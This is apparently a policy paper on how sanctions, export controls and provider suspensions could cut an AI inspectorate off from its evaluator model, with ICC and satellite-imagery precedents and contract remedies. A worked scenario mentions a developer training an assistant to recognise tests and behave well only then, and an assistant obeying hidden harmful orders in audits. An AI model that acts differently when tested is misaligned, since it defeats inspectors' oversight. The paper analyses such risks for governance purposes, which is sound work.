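*When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) describes how a software supplier cut off a sanctioned company. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company 49.13% owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and office software, although there is no public evidence that the EU told it to. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services shortly before a hearing. Christakis thinks a multinational with European staff and shared systems may find it safest to "suspend globally first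 and ask questions later".

Similarly, Adobe announced in 2019 that it would cut off its users in Venezuela to comply with a US executive order, but it obtained a licence within weeks and restored service. Amsterdam Trade Bank went bankrupt in April 2022 while still solvent, after other banks blocked its accounts and many of its digital suppliers said they could no longer support it. The EU had not sanctioned the bank, but the United States and Britain had sanctioned its Russian parent.

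These cases suggest that an inspectorate could lose its evaluator model even if a licence allowed the provider to keep supplying it. The inspectorate would probably get the model back if OFAC confirmed that the service was lawful, but that could take weeks, and terms like Anthropic's would let the provider end the contract in the meantime.

Using a European provider would reduce the risk from American sanctions but add a risk from European ones. Under the European Commission's guidance on frozen assets, services can count as "economic resources", which companies may not make available to a listed party. Microsoft suspended services to Nayara in response to European sanctions.

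### Whether the law protects a model's answers as information

An exception in the 1977 act might help. Congress amended the act in 1988 and 1994 so that the president cannot use it to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. The exception applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission", and the act lists publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds as examples. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on this exception when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok.

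An evaluator model's answer is text, so it seems to count as information. Legion LegalTech made roughly this argument in its lawsuit over Fable, but the case ended without a ruling.

The main difficulty is that OFAC's regulations usually limit the act's exception to material "fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction. A model writes each answer after the customer asks for it, unlike a newspaper article, which exists before a foreign reader buys it. OFAC also tends to exclude business consulting, and an evaluator model that designs tests to order resembles a consultant more than a publisher. Saved transcripts from earlier audits would have a stronger claim to the exception than the next audit, because they already exist. The model's weights also exist in advance, but the exception does not cover certain exports that other laws control.

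Americans who work for a listed body may have a separate argument under the First Amendment. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine temporarily barred the government from enforcing the order against two human rights advocates who wanted to advise the court's prosecutor. That decision protected people's speech, and it is unclear whether a company could claim the same protection for its model's answers. A cautious provider would probably not want to be the first to test this in court.

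### The court's officials and their software

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The United States never joined it. President Trump's order followed the court's arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Thorne notes that Trump had already sanctioned senior court officials in his first term, including Fatou Bensouda, then the chief prosecutor. Under the new order, the United States at first sanctioned only her successor, Karim Khan.

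In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both accounts could be true, because Microsoft could disconnect one official while still serving the court. The company also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection, so the court may have played a part. Who switched off the account is still not publicly clear. An inspectorate might have the same dispute if its provider locked out a chief inspector who was under sanctions but kept serving everyone else.

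The court depended on Microsoft for more than email. Thorne describes an evidence platform that Microsoft and Accenture had helped to build, which used AI and machine learning. The platform received 74,803 submissions with 401,488 electronic files in the year to October 2024. Shortly before the order, staff had said that they stored essentially all their evidence in the cloud and that losing Microsoft's cloud service would paralyse investigations. Thorne thought the court could perhaps download the evidence, but it would then lose the AI tools for searching and sorting it. An AI inspectorate that kept its transcripts but lost its evaluator model would have a similar problem.

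In autumn 2025 the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source suite from a company that the German government owns. To prepare for further sanctions, the court had stopped using Microsoft software by September 2026, according to a report by the Dutch news agency ANP in Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026), Microsoft instead ended the relationship because of the sanctions. The Dutch account is more convincing because the court had been planning the change for about a year.

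Meanwhile, the United States kept imposing sanctions, listing judges, deputy prosecutors, Palestinian human rights groups and Francesca Albanese, an independent expert who reports to the UN on the Palestinian territories. Each time, OFAC gave Americans a short period to end their dealings. OFAC published the terms for people listed in June 2025 (OFAC, 2025) and later did the same for those listed in December. Two summaries on the policy website PolicyRisk, *Treasury Allows Quick Wrap-Up of ICC Sanctions Deals* (2025) and *Sanctions Paused Briefly for Human Rights Groups' Transactions* (2025), cover the listings in between.

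| Who the United States listed | Date of listing | End of the wind-down licence | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges of the court | 5 June 2025 | 8 July 2025 | 33 days |
| Judge Nicolas Guillou and other officials | 20 August 2025 | 19 September 2025 | 30 days |
| Three Palestinian human rights groups | 4 September 2025 | 4 October 2025 | 30 days |
| Further judges | 18 December 2025 | 17 January 2026 | 30 days |
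| The court itself | 9 October 2026 | 7 April 2027 | 180 days |

The licences for August and September 2025 allowed payments to the listed parties only into frozen American accounts. A listed inspectorate could therefore finish its business with a provider under such a licence, but could not use any refund.

### The listing of the court and General License 14

By October 2026 the United States had sanctioned 17 people under the order, and it then sanctioned the International Criminal Court as a whole. *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio promising to ban transactions with the court, "cutting off their resources and crippling its ability to operate against us". Quell reports that the sanctions cut the court off from US technology companies and give American businesses six months to end their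 ties with it.

OFAC issued four licences the same day, and they are more lenient towards technology companies than this suggests. Legal 500's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, summarises them. General License 13 lets Americans maintain or wind down their operations and contracts with the court until 7 April 2027. It covers member states' contributions, salaries, insurance, utilities and other routine expenses. General Licenses 15 and 16 deal with pensions and certain detainees.

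General License 14 matters most for an AI inspectorate. OFAC's title for it refers to "Certain Transactions Related to Telecommunications and Enterprise Software". Steptoe describes it as authorising telecommunications services, internet-based communications, cloud services and enterprise software support. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), relayed a slightly broader account from the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, which said American IT companies may provide, develop and maintain enterprise software for the court.

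The licence appears to have no end date. The newspaper reported that it runs for no fixed term, and Steptoe gives an expiry date for General License 13 but none for General License 14. The six-month deadline therefore seems to apply more to the court's banks and insurers than to its software suppliers. OFAC can still revoke the licence at any time. If the Dutch account of the court's preparations is right, the court gave up Microsoft's software shortly before the United States allowed Microsoft to keep supplying it.

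Whether a rented AI model would fit depends partly on how the inspectorate uses it.

- API access probably fits best, because it closely resembles an ordinary cloud service. The argument is stronger if the inspectorate rents the model through a large cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock.
- A licensed copy on the inspectorate's own machines looks more like enterprise software. If the licence covers only "support", the provider might be allowed to maintain a copy it had already delivered but not to deliver a new one.
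- An evaluator model with loosened safety filters is the hardest case. It attacks other AI systems, which is a long way from email and document storage, and a provider might doubt that OFAC had this in mind.

The wording on cloud services and enterprise software is essential because OFAC's telecommunications licences are often narrower. OFAC says that General License 25G, for Russia, covers telecommunications, the exchange of communications over the internet, and related software, hardware and technology. An automated audit sends requests over the internet, but an inspectorate could hardly describe it as an exchange of communications in that sense.

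A provider could ask OFAC for guidance or a specific licence to remove the doubt. But it would have to want the inspectorate's business enough to ask, and it would probably suspend service while it waited.

The licence also concerns dealings with the court, so it is less clear how it applies to officials whom the United States has sanctioned individually. An inspectorate might lawfully hold an account that its director, if sanctioned, could not log in to.

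### What has happened since October

The court was still operating at the end of November, when EenVandaag's *Internationaal Strafhof staat onder zware Amerikaanse druk, maar zet door* (2026) described its preparations for the trial of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte. Its most urgent problem was that its bank, ABN AMRO, which pays the staff's salaries, was threatening to close its accounts because companies that dealt with the court after April could face enormous fines. Dirk Gotink, a member of the European Parliament, proposed moving the accounts to the Dutch central bank or the European Central Bank.

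An inspectorate could have the same problem. Even if a licence let an American company supply the evaluator model, the inspectorate would need a bank willing to send the payment.

Judge Guillou told EenVandaag that everything disappears when a person is put on the sanctions list. He had booked a hotel in France through Expedia, an American travel company, and lost the reservation 12 hours later. An inspector on the list might struggle to travel to an inspection, even if the inspectorate still had access to the model.

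The court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, did not blame the banks and insurers, saying that they were not there to carry geopolitical risks and that the states that founded the court now had to keep it running. The EU has one tool for this, a *blocking statute* that can forbid European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the European Commission on 3 November to activate it before General License 13 expires. The Dutch foreign minister had called it the "nuclear option".

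Under the statute, European companies could face penalties from the EU if they obeyed the American sanctions and from the United States if they did not. The statute might still keep a Dutch bank working with the court. It would do less for an inspectorate that rented an American model, since the EU cannot order a company in California to keep that model running.

### Whether a member state would do the same

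The United States never accepted the court's authority over Americans, and Rubio called it a "fake" court when he announced the sanctions. An AI inspectorate would be in a better position if its provider's home state had joined the agreement and helped to write the inspection rules. That state would also want the inspectorate to check its rivals, and it might lose its best evidence about what they were doing if it shut down the evaluator model.

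The home state seems unlikely to sanction an entire inspectorate while it remains a member. Sanctions on individual inspectors are easier to imagine. Under the 2025 order, the United States took 20 months to go from sanctioning the prosecutor to sanctioning the whole court, and during that time it could deny that it was attacking the institution. A home state that disliked one finding could sanction the inspector who signed it and still claim to support the agreement.

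US membership of the UN did not protect Albanese either. The United States sanctioned her even though the UN Human Rights Council had appointed her as an expert. The parallel is only partial, because the United States had withdrawn from the Council earlier in 2025 while remaining in the UN.

The court also got into trouble for investigating an American ally. Similarly, the home state might put pressure on an AI inspectorate for reporting that a company in an allied state had broken the agreement, even if nobody had accused the home state's own companies of anything.

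In *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), an interview published before the court's listing, Benjamin Thorne suggests that the US administration may see the court as an "institutional pilot", or a test of methods it could use against other bodies. There is little evidence of such a plan so far, but suppliers now know how the sanctions work, and a future administration would not have to invent them.

An inspectorate also could not count on the United States and China to restrain each other, because large states that compete over AI can still agree that an international body has become too independent. EenVandaag reports that at a summit in China in November, Trump called the court completely derailed and, together with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, warned it not to abuse its power.

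China could also sanction an inspectorate that depended on a Chinese model. In March 2021, after the EU sanctioned Chinese officials over Xinjiang, China sanctioned the EU Council's Political and Security Committee and several European politicians and researchers. It barred these people from entering China and restricted their institutions from doing business there. These restrictions had little practical effect on a committee of European diplomats, but they would matter much more to an inspectorate that needed a Chinese provider and entry to Chinese laboratories.

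If the home state left the agreement, the inspectorate's position would be much more like the court's, because the home state could then argue that a foreign body was claiming authority over it without its consent. The inspectorate's legal immunities might protect its property and staff in states that still recognised them, but they would not require a private company to keep selling it a service.

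### When the inspected company is under sanctions

Sanctions on a company could disrupt its inspection even if the inspectorate itself is not sanctioned. Suppose the inspectorate is based in Vienna, rents an American evaluator model and has to inspect a Chinese developer that the United States has sanctioned. The American provider's customer is the inspectorate, but US sanctions generally prohibit services for the benefit of a sanctioned party as well as services to it.

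The Chinese developer could benefit from the test. If the agreement required a successful test before release, passing would be worth a great deal of money. If the inspectorate handed over transcripts so that the developer could repair a fault, the developer would also get a free security review, partly written by the American model. In September 2026 an individual agreed to pay $1.4 million to settle a case about management consulting and advice for a leading Iranian software company, according to MLex (2026). That person worked for the company directly, so the comparison is rough, but the case confirms that OFAC treats expert advice to a software company as a service.

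The inspectorate would have a good counterargument if the test was compulsory and could lead to penalties, because a developer does not obviously benefit from an inspection it would rather avoid. The inspectorate could strengthen this argument by reporting only whether the model complied, although the developer would then have less evidence to check the finding. A provider might still refuse the job or ask for a specific licence first, because the legal position is uncertain. OFAC said in September that it would start from a presumption of denial when considering licences for Iran.

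Holding the developer's model creates a further problem. If an American cloud company ran the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe, a sanctioned developer's weights would be property held by that company, which might have to freeze them and report them to OFAC. Developers would be unwilling to send their most valuable asset to a data centre where that could happen.

The effect of US restrictions on an inspection depends largely on which list the inspected company is on. BIS put the Chinese AI developer Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025. That list restricts exports of American goods, software and technology to a company but does not prohibit every service. The Treasury's restrictions on SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, were narrower and concerned investment in its securities. Under those measures alone, an inspectorate could probably use an American model to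 help test either company's systems, as long as it did not transfer controlled technology. Listing as a Specially Designated National would be far more serious. OFAC also treats a company as listed if listed parties own at least half of it, so an inspectorate would have to check a developer's shareholders too.

A new listing could interrupt an inspection that had already begun. On 19 October 2026 OFAC issued a wind-down licence for entities it had blocked the same day, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026). It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which provides for sanctions over the theft of trade secrets. American AI companies already accuse foreign competitors of copying their models through distillation. It is debatable whether distillation is theft of a trade secret, but an administration that thought it was could try to use this law against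 a developer under inspection. If OFAC allowed 30 days to wind down, as it did for most of the court's officials, the inspectorate might have to rush the remaining tests or switch to another evaluator model.

### Licences for international organisations' official business

OFAC already has general licences that resolve some of these difficulties. In December 2022 it added them to many sanctions programmes to authorise the official business of certain international organisations. The licences cover the UN, its specialised agencies and related organisations, several development banks and the Red Cross, along with these organisations' employees, grantees and contractors.

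Such a licence would help an inspectorate test a sanctioned company's model. The provider could argue that it was the inspectorate's contractor and that the test was official business. The provider would not have to show that the developer gained nothing from the result.

The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates count as related organisations of the UN, so an AI inspectorate with a similar link would probably be covered by the licence. A body that a few states set up on their own would be covered only if OFAC added its name. The inspectorate would also have to check each sanctions programme separately, because a licence for one programme does not automatically apply to another.

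These licences would help much less if the United States sanctioned the inspectorate itself. They let an organisation deal with a listed party in the course of its work, and OFAC would be unlikely to let an organisation use one to escape its own listing. OFAC's *General License No. 7* in the court programme covers only the official business of the US government, including work by its grantees and contractors. An inspectorate could in theory qualify by carrying out inspections under a US government contract, but China would then have good reason to reject the findings.

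## What a cutoff does to an inspection, and who gains

How much a cutoff harms an inspection depends largely on when it happens. An inspectorate that loses its evaluator model during planning can wait or find another. If it loses the model during testing, it may never be able to collect the same evidence again.

### A 30-day inspection that stops on day 12

Suppose an inspectorate has 30 days to check a coding assistant against an agreement that forbids 60 behaviours. The inspectors run 20 audits for each behaviour and can cover four behaviours a day. On day 12 they lose access to the evaluator model. Access returns 18 days later, the length of the June order, on day 30, when the report is due.

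| Stage | Planned days | What the inspectors finish | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1–5 | All of it | Nothing |
| Testing | 6–20 | 24 behaviours | 36 behaviours |
| Follow-up of suspicious results | 21–26 | Nothing | All of it |
| Report | 27–30 | A report on 24 behaviours | Any conclusion about the whole model |

The inspectors lose 15 of the 21 days on which they had planned to use the evaluator. If the assistant has one forbidden behaviour and they test in random order, they have a 60% chance of never testing for it. They could lower that risk by testing for the most serious behaviours first.

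Being unable to follow up on a worrying result may do more harm than missing the tests that hadn't started. Suppose the agreement tolerates failure in up to 10% of attempts, and the assistant obeyed a hidden harmful order in 4 of 20 audits. The observed rate is 20%, but with so few audits the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. The inspectors had planned 80 more audits of this behaviour. If the assistant had kept failing at the same rate, they would have had 20 failures in 100 and a plausible range of 13% to 29%, which is entirely above the limit. They would also have varied the scenario. If the developer objects that the original scenario was unrealistic, the inspectors can't check by running a different one.

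Some work can continue. The inspectors have 480 saved transcripts, and four people could read them all in a working week at 20 minutes each.

Meanwhile the developer has 18 days to change its system. If the assistant runs on the developer's own computers, the developer has a record of every test and failure. It could train the fault away or add a filter. Users would be safer, but the inspectors might no longer be able to show that the developer had broken the agreement. Worse, the developer could train the assistant to recognise the tests and behave well only then. If inspectors recorded a checksum of the weights (a short code that changes if the file does) on day 1, they could detect a change. But developers often update commercial models, so a new checksum would not prove that anyone was hiding something.

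Nuclear inspectors have a name for what they lose in such a gap, *continuity of knowledge*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lost it for Iran's enriched uranium after the attacks of June 2025. Its guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but by November 2026 it still could not verify the stockpile, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) quotes the agency as saying that it had also lost track of Iran's centrifuge production, and that this was knowledge "which it will not be able to restore". Inspectors may one day find and weigh the uranium, but they can't go back and watch the centrifuges being made. Similarly, an AI inspectorate could test a sealed copy of the weights after a cutoff, but not a version that the developer had overwritten. (Iran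 kept the inspectors out, so that gap has been far longer than one caused by losing a tool.)

If the inspected state agreed to wait, the inspectors could finish on day 48. They would first have to recheck the evaluator, because it might return with different filters. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, even before it added the June filter. An audit that ran on day 11 might therefore be blocked on day 30.

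The cutoff helps a developer that has broken the agreement and hurts one that has kept it. If the agreement requires a completed inspection before release, the innocent developer has to delay its product another 18 days.

### How the four routes compare

The table uses American and company practice, since most of the known cases come from there.

| Route | Usual warning | Who decides | Do other providers in the same state fall too? | Chance of reversal |
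|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the provider | None for a suspension; 30 days if Anthropic ends the contract | The company, sometimes at its government's request | No, unless the government asks them all | Fair for a public body with political support; poor for an ordinary account |
| Retirement | Usually two weeks to six months | The company | No | Poor |
| Export control | About 90 minutes for the June letter; possibly months for a published rule | The Commerce Department | Not with a letter to one company; yes with a general rule | Good in June, but the department can reimpose the requirement |
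| Sanctions | Often 30 days to wind down, 180 for the International Criminal Court | The State Department or the Treasury | Yes, unless a licence covers the service | Poor while the political dispute lasts, though a licence may restore some services |

A model's retirement is the easiest cutoff to plan for, because a 30-day inspection fits within Anthropic's 60 days' notice. A wind-down licence might also leave just enough time, but suppliers often stop before they have to. A suspension or a letter could stop the inspection on any day.

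The June order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the order therefore did little for security and gave OpenAI an advantage. An inspectorate could have switched to GPT-5.5, though it would have had to change evaluators halfway through an inspection. But a government can also stop a whole industry from supplying a service without a formal order. In April 2026 the United States asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold pictures of Iran and the surrounding conflict indefinitely, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. AI model providers might well comply with a similar request.

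### Ukraine's satellite images, March 2025

Satellite imagery is probably the closest existing parallel to a rented evaluator model. A few companies supply it, and Wall, in *Debrief*, calls it a cornerstone of international nuclear monitoring.

The US government buys commercial satellite images, and its National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency shares them with more than 55 partner countries through an online portal. In early March 2025 President Trump paused intelligence and military aid to Ukraine, and the agency suspended Ukraine's accounts. Ukrainian forces lost access on 6 March, a Ukrainian military source told ABC News (Seyler 2025). Users regained access by 12 March, according to a Ukrainian report relayed by the Kyiv Independent. The suspension therefore lasted about six days and ended just after talks in Jeddah where the US agreed to resume its support.

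The suspension was narrow. Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) reported that Ukraine could still buy images directly from the companies, and that Maxar, which runs the portal, had changed nothing for its other customers. US law lets the government order companies to withhold images, a power known as "shutter control", but the government had never used that power and did not do so then.

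American officials were open about the purpose of the pause in intelligence sharing. In CBS News' *Envoy Keith Kellogg compares Ukraine intel sharing pause*, Trump's envoy said the Ukrainians had brought it on themselves and that the United States was trying to get their attention. The Cipher Brief reports that he called it a "forcing function", and that the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, said the wider pause would end once there was a date for peace talks.

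The harm from losing the images is hard to measure because Ukraine lost other American intelligence at the same time. Kyiv Independent's *The Counteroffensive* describes nearly a week in which civilians faced missile and drone attacks and the army faced Russian offensives without that help.

The comparison with an AI inspectorate has several limits:

- Ukraine was a country at war receiving aid from an ally. An inspectorate would be a neutral body, and its members might include the state that cut it off.
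- The US government had bought the images and was sharing them. The closest equivalent would be an inspectorate that used an evaluator model through a member state's government account. An inspectorate with its own contract would be more like Ukraine buying directly from a company, which remained possible.
- The companies could keep photographing Ukraine during the suspension, so Ukraine could in principle look at the missed days later. An audit that nobody runs leaves no record to look at.

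The case does show that a state will use access to a monitoring service as leverage, even against a partner that badly needs it. It also shows that access can return within days once the two sides make a deal.

### When a home state would want a cutoff

**To win a concession.** This is likely to be the main motive when the home state has a dispute with the inspectorate or its members, who can give it something it wants. That might be a say over who inspects, or something unrelated to AI. The home state would have to admit, or at least hint, that it was behind the cutoff, because the other side must know what would end it. The cutoff should be short if the other side gives in, though giving in might encourage the home state to try again.

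**A home state might cut off access to shield its own company**, and it would rather hide that reason. The temptation would be greatest during follow-up, when inspectors have a suspicious result but no proof yet. The 2026 satellite imagery blackout suggests how hard such a motive would be to establish. The California company Planet Labs said it wanted to keep adversaries from using its pictures to target allied forces and civilians. In CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), the nonproliferation researcher Sam Lair accepts that concern but says a two-week delay would have dealt with it. He guesses that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassing revelations about the war. Journalists had used satellite images to show that the United States had probably struck a school, killing 175 people. The government bodies that CJR asked either declined to comment or did not respond.

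A home state might cut off access to delay a finding. A report that would embarrass a government before a summit might matter much less a month later. Delay could be the main motive when the inspectorate has a fixed deadline and the home state only needs to get past a particular date. A cutoff of 18 days, as in the invented inspection, would be enough, and the home state could then restore access and claim that it had done no lasting harm. If a rival's company needed a completed inspection before it could release a model, the home state might also want to delay a *favourable* finding to give its own companies more time.

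In most other inspections of a rival, the home state should want the evaluator model to keep running, especially if it suspects the rival of cheating, since a cutoff would give the rival time to hide the evidence. An export control letter or a sanctions designation would also stop every inspection that used the model, including those the home state wanted. A state trying to protect one company would do better to ask the provider to refuse certain tests. Inspectors should therefore be more suspicious of a narrow refusal during one sensitive inspection than of a broad order like June's, which probably had nothing to do with any inspection.

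### What a cutoff costs the home state

A home state that cuts off foreign users gives them a reason to buy elsewhere. Three days after the June order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described it as another step towards making such cutoffs normal, and called for more European autonomy. Traders Union's *European firms reduce reliance on American AI providers* reports that Siemens, Renault and Orange use several AI providers, and that the order sped up a shift that had already begun. Satellite companies faced a similar reaction after the Ukraine suspension, when more governments became interested in building their own "sovereign" space capabilities, according to CJR.

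So far the commercial damage looks limited. The German software company SAP wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable", as quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Fortune (2026) carries advice that European businesses should secure control over the most important parts of their AI systems rather than aim for self-sufficiency everywhere. Businesses that follow this advice would still buy a lot of American AI.

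The cost is also a weak deterrent because it comes slowly and falls mostly on companies, while officials benefit from a cutoff at once. Officials would probably worry more about losing an inspection they wanted. A home state would therefore pose the greatest risk to an inspectorate when its own companies were under inspection and it had little interest in the results of inspecting its rivals.

### Whether the threat alone would change an inspectorate's conduct

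An inspectorate that knows it could lose its evaluator model might choose gentler tests for the home state's companies, or put off a damaging finding until other inspections were finished. The home state would then get much of what it wanted without ordering a cutoff.

There is good evidence that suppliers behave this way. Planet began delaying images of the Gulf in March 2026, before the government's request. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* quotes Planet as saying that no government had required this and that it was "Planet's decision". Its competitor Vantor, formerly Maxar, also restricted images and said nobody had ordered it to. CBS News notes that both companies have US government contracts. *Humanitarian organizations have expressed concern over Iran's restrictions on satellite imagery* reports that Bill Greer, a former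 Maxar employee, told BBC Verify that compliance is hardly voluntary when a company's biggest customer also regulates it. Both companies may simply have wanted to protect troops and civilians.

The evidence for inspectors and courts is weaker. The International Criminal Court issued its warrant for Netanyahu even though the United States had sanctioned its officials before. The IAEA depends on Iran to let its inspectors back in, yet in November 2026 it told its members that the lack of information about Iran's nuclear sites was "a matter of proliferation concern", the Associated Press reported. But Iran had already shut the inspectors out of those sites, so the agency had less access to lose.

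The temptation should depend on how long a cutoff would last. Suppose an inspectorate is running ten inspections at once and believes a particular finding carries a 5% risk of a cutoff. If the cutoff lasted 18 days, the inspectorate would lose up to 180 inspection days, so the expected loss would be nine. Few inspectors would bury a serious finding to avoid that. If the inspectorate needed six months to replace the evaluator, the expected loss would be about 90 days, or three complete inspections, and a manager might look for reasons to wait.

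The provider could also change the inspection without the inspectors choosing to change it. If it feared its government, it might tighten the filters on the inspectorate's account before anyone asked, much as Planet delayed its images. The inspectors would then run milder tests because the evaluator refused the harsher ones.

Even an inspectorate that resisted this pressure might be accused of giving in to it. If it used an American model and found more violations in Chinese systems than in American ones, China could say the inspectorate had gone easy on its supplier's country. The findings alone could not settle the argument, so the inspectorate would need to show that it had tested both countries' systems equally hard, and which tests it had planned and then dropped.

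## Contract terms against a cutoff

A good contract would help an inspectorate recover faster from a cutoff, which would make the threat of one less effective. The provider could promise to keep one version of the evaluator model running, to pass on early warnings of a cutoff, and to help the inspectorate switch models. It could not promise to break the law of its home state, so a contract protects an inspectorate much better against a cutoff by the company than against one ordered by the government.

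Providers' standard terms are a poor starting point because they reserve broad rights to suspend a customer. According to *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), by the British law firm Bristows, customers can negotiate better terms if the deal is large or strategic enough. An inspectorate would spend little, but a company might value being the provider that rival states trust. Instead of the provider's terms, the inspectorate could start from the United Nations' *General Conditions of Contract* (2012) for buying services. Under these conditions, a supplier's own terms do not bind the UN unless an authorised procurement official signs a formal amendment.

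### Keeping one version in service

The contract should name the exact model version and the date until which the provider must serve it. A two-year term would cover two yearly inspections and leave most of a year for disputes over the second. During that term, the provider should also have to keep the filters, the instructions it adds and the precision of the stored weights unchanged, since a change to any of these can alter the evaluator's answers.

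A provider will reasonably want an exception for urgent security fixes. It may also have to tighten its filters to satisfy its government, as Anthropic did in June. Spencer Fane advises customers to settle in advance whether a change the government demands counts as a material change in the service. For an inspectorate, the most useful term would require the provider to announce the change the same day and label every blocked request, so that inspectors could count blocked tests separately.

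The inspectorate also needs minimum notice before the provider retires the version. Six months would be enough if the old version and its successor were both available throughout, so that inspectors could compare them. The contract should also guarantee a daily number of requests, because a provider that had moved most of its computers to a newer model could honour the notice period and still serve the old one too slowly for an inspection. At four behaviours a day, the hypothetical 30-day inspection could take 4,800 requests daily.

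### Keeping the account open

A suspension clause would list the permitted reasons, require the provider to give its reason in writing, and limit the suspension to the affected account or type of request. But a provider has to act within minutes if someone steals an inspector's login, so the contract could allow an emergency block of 24 hours, after which the provider must restore service or show its evidence. The inspectors would still test four fewer behaviours each time this happened, so the contract should also cap the total hours of emergency blocks in one inspection.

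An annex to the contract would permit dangerous-capability testing and list the kinds of test the inspectorate may run. The provider would loosen its filters for those tests and agree not to treat a blocked or reworded request as a breach. The annex should also let inspectors give transcripts to the inspected developer, since doing so might otherwise break the provider's rule against helping competitors. But inspectors can't list every test in advance, and the provider would learn from a detailed annex what they were looking for, which matters most when they inspect the provider's own models.

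The provider may also have promised its government that it will report misuse, as Anthropic has. The inspectorate should ask the provider to check with a named inspector before reporting anything from the inspectorate's account. It is unclear whether Anthropic's commitments to the US government would allow such a check. The United Nations conditions similarly require a supplier to give the UN time to object before making a legally required disclosure of confidential information.

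Finally, the contract should require the provider to continue the service during a dispute, so that inspectors can finish their work. Otherwise, a provider can win by cutting off access and waiting, since arbitration will outlast almost any inspection.

If the provider cut off access anyway, the inspectorate would need a quick order to restore it. Common-law courts often prefer to award money rather than order a company to keep providing a service. Some arbitration rules provide for an emergency arbitrator, and the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's rules call for a decision within five days after the arbitrator receives the case. Even a five-day interruption would set the inspectors back by 20 behaviours.

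### Warnings and licences

Spencer Fane recommends that AI companies declare that no export order is pending or threatened against their models, and promise to tell customers promptly if that changes. Notice of the June letter would have helped very little, because Anthropic had only about 90 minutes to comply, but it might have helped more to hear about the earlier dispute. David Sacks says officials had already asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5. An inspectorate that knew this could have run its most important tests first.

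The duty should therefore cover informal requests as well as orders. The UN's wording is broad enough to do this, since it requires a supplier to report any outside authority that seeks to impose "instructions concerning or restrictions on" its work. Such a term in the UK AI Security Institute's agreements would have required Anthropic and OpenAI to tell the institute about the White House's request to withhold new models. But a government can order a company to keep a request secret, and a company may prefer not to annoy its regulator by reporting one.

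The provider may also learn of an order no sooner than the inspectorate does. Quell (2026), in *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC*, reported on 21 September that American officials had told the Dutch government to expect new sanctions against the International Criminal Court, which the Netherlands hosts. The United States listed the court 18 days later. An inspectorate would do well to ask its host state to pass on any such warning.

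If an order does require a licence, the provider should have to apply for one. Bristows suggests that the provider find out which export controls apply and obtain the permits, while the customer promises to obey their conditions. According to a United Nations training text, *General and Special terms and Conditions of a Contract* (2009), UN contracts for goods usually have a clause on export licensing. The UN's conditions for services have none, so an inspectorate that rented a model would have to add one.

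The clause should give the company one or two working days to apply and let the inspectorate add its own statement to the application. The two sides could draft most of the application before any order arrives. However, the clause would only require the company to apply. The application could still fail, and officials can leave it unanswered until the inspection is over.

### Moving to another model and recovering the cost

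If the inspectorate loses access to the evaluator model, the contract should require the provider to hand over the saved transcripts, the settings and a record of blocked requests, and to supply its best remaining model immediately. A substitute could have worked in June, when the government's order left Claude Opus 4.8 running, but only for an inspectorate that had already measured how many faults Opus 4.8 finds. The contract also can't make a provider want to help a customer move to a competitor.

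The contract could require the company to pay for lost work, but it is hard to set the payment at a useful level. Ten inspectors who each earn $100,000 a year cost about $49,000 in salaries over 18 days, which a large AI company would hardly notice. The greater loss might be a model version that the developer overwrites before anyone can test it again, and nobody can calculate what that is worth. The contract could fix a larger sum for each lost day, so that the inspectorate wouldn't have to prove its losses. But courts in some countries refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is far out of proportion to the interest it protects.

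The inspectorate should pay monthly and not in advance, because US sanctions would freeze any refund.

### When the home state forbids the service

A provider can't be in breach for obeying a valid order if the contract or the general law excuses it, and usually both do.

Most commercial contracts have a *force majeure* clause, which excuses a party when an event beyond its control prevents it from performing. According to a study by the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London, cited by Bristows, AI companies' standard terms often count a government order as such an event, and the customer usually has to keep paying.

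Even without that clause, the provider could rely on *illegality*. American contract law generally excuses a company when a government order makes performance impracticable, unless the company took on that risk. English courts generally will not enforce a duty that is illegal in the country where it must be performed. If the evaluator model runs on computers in California, an American order would therefore override a contract under English law. The inspectorate could require the provider to run the model in Europe, but an American company would still face penalties at home.

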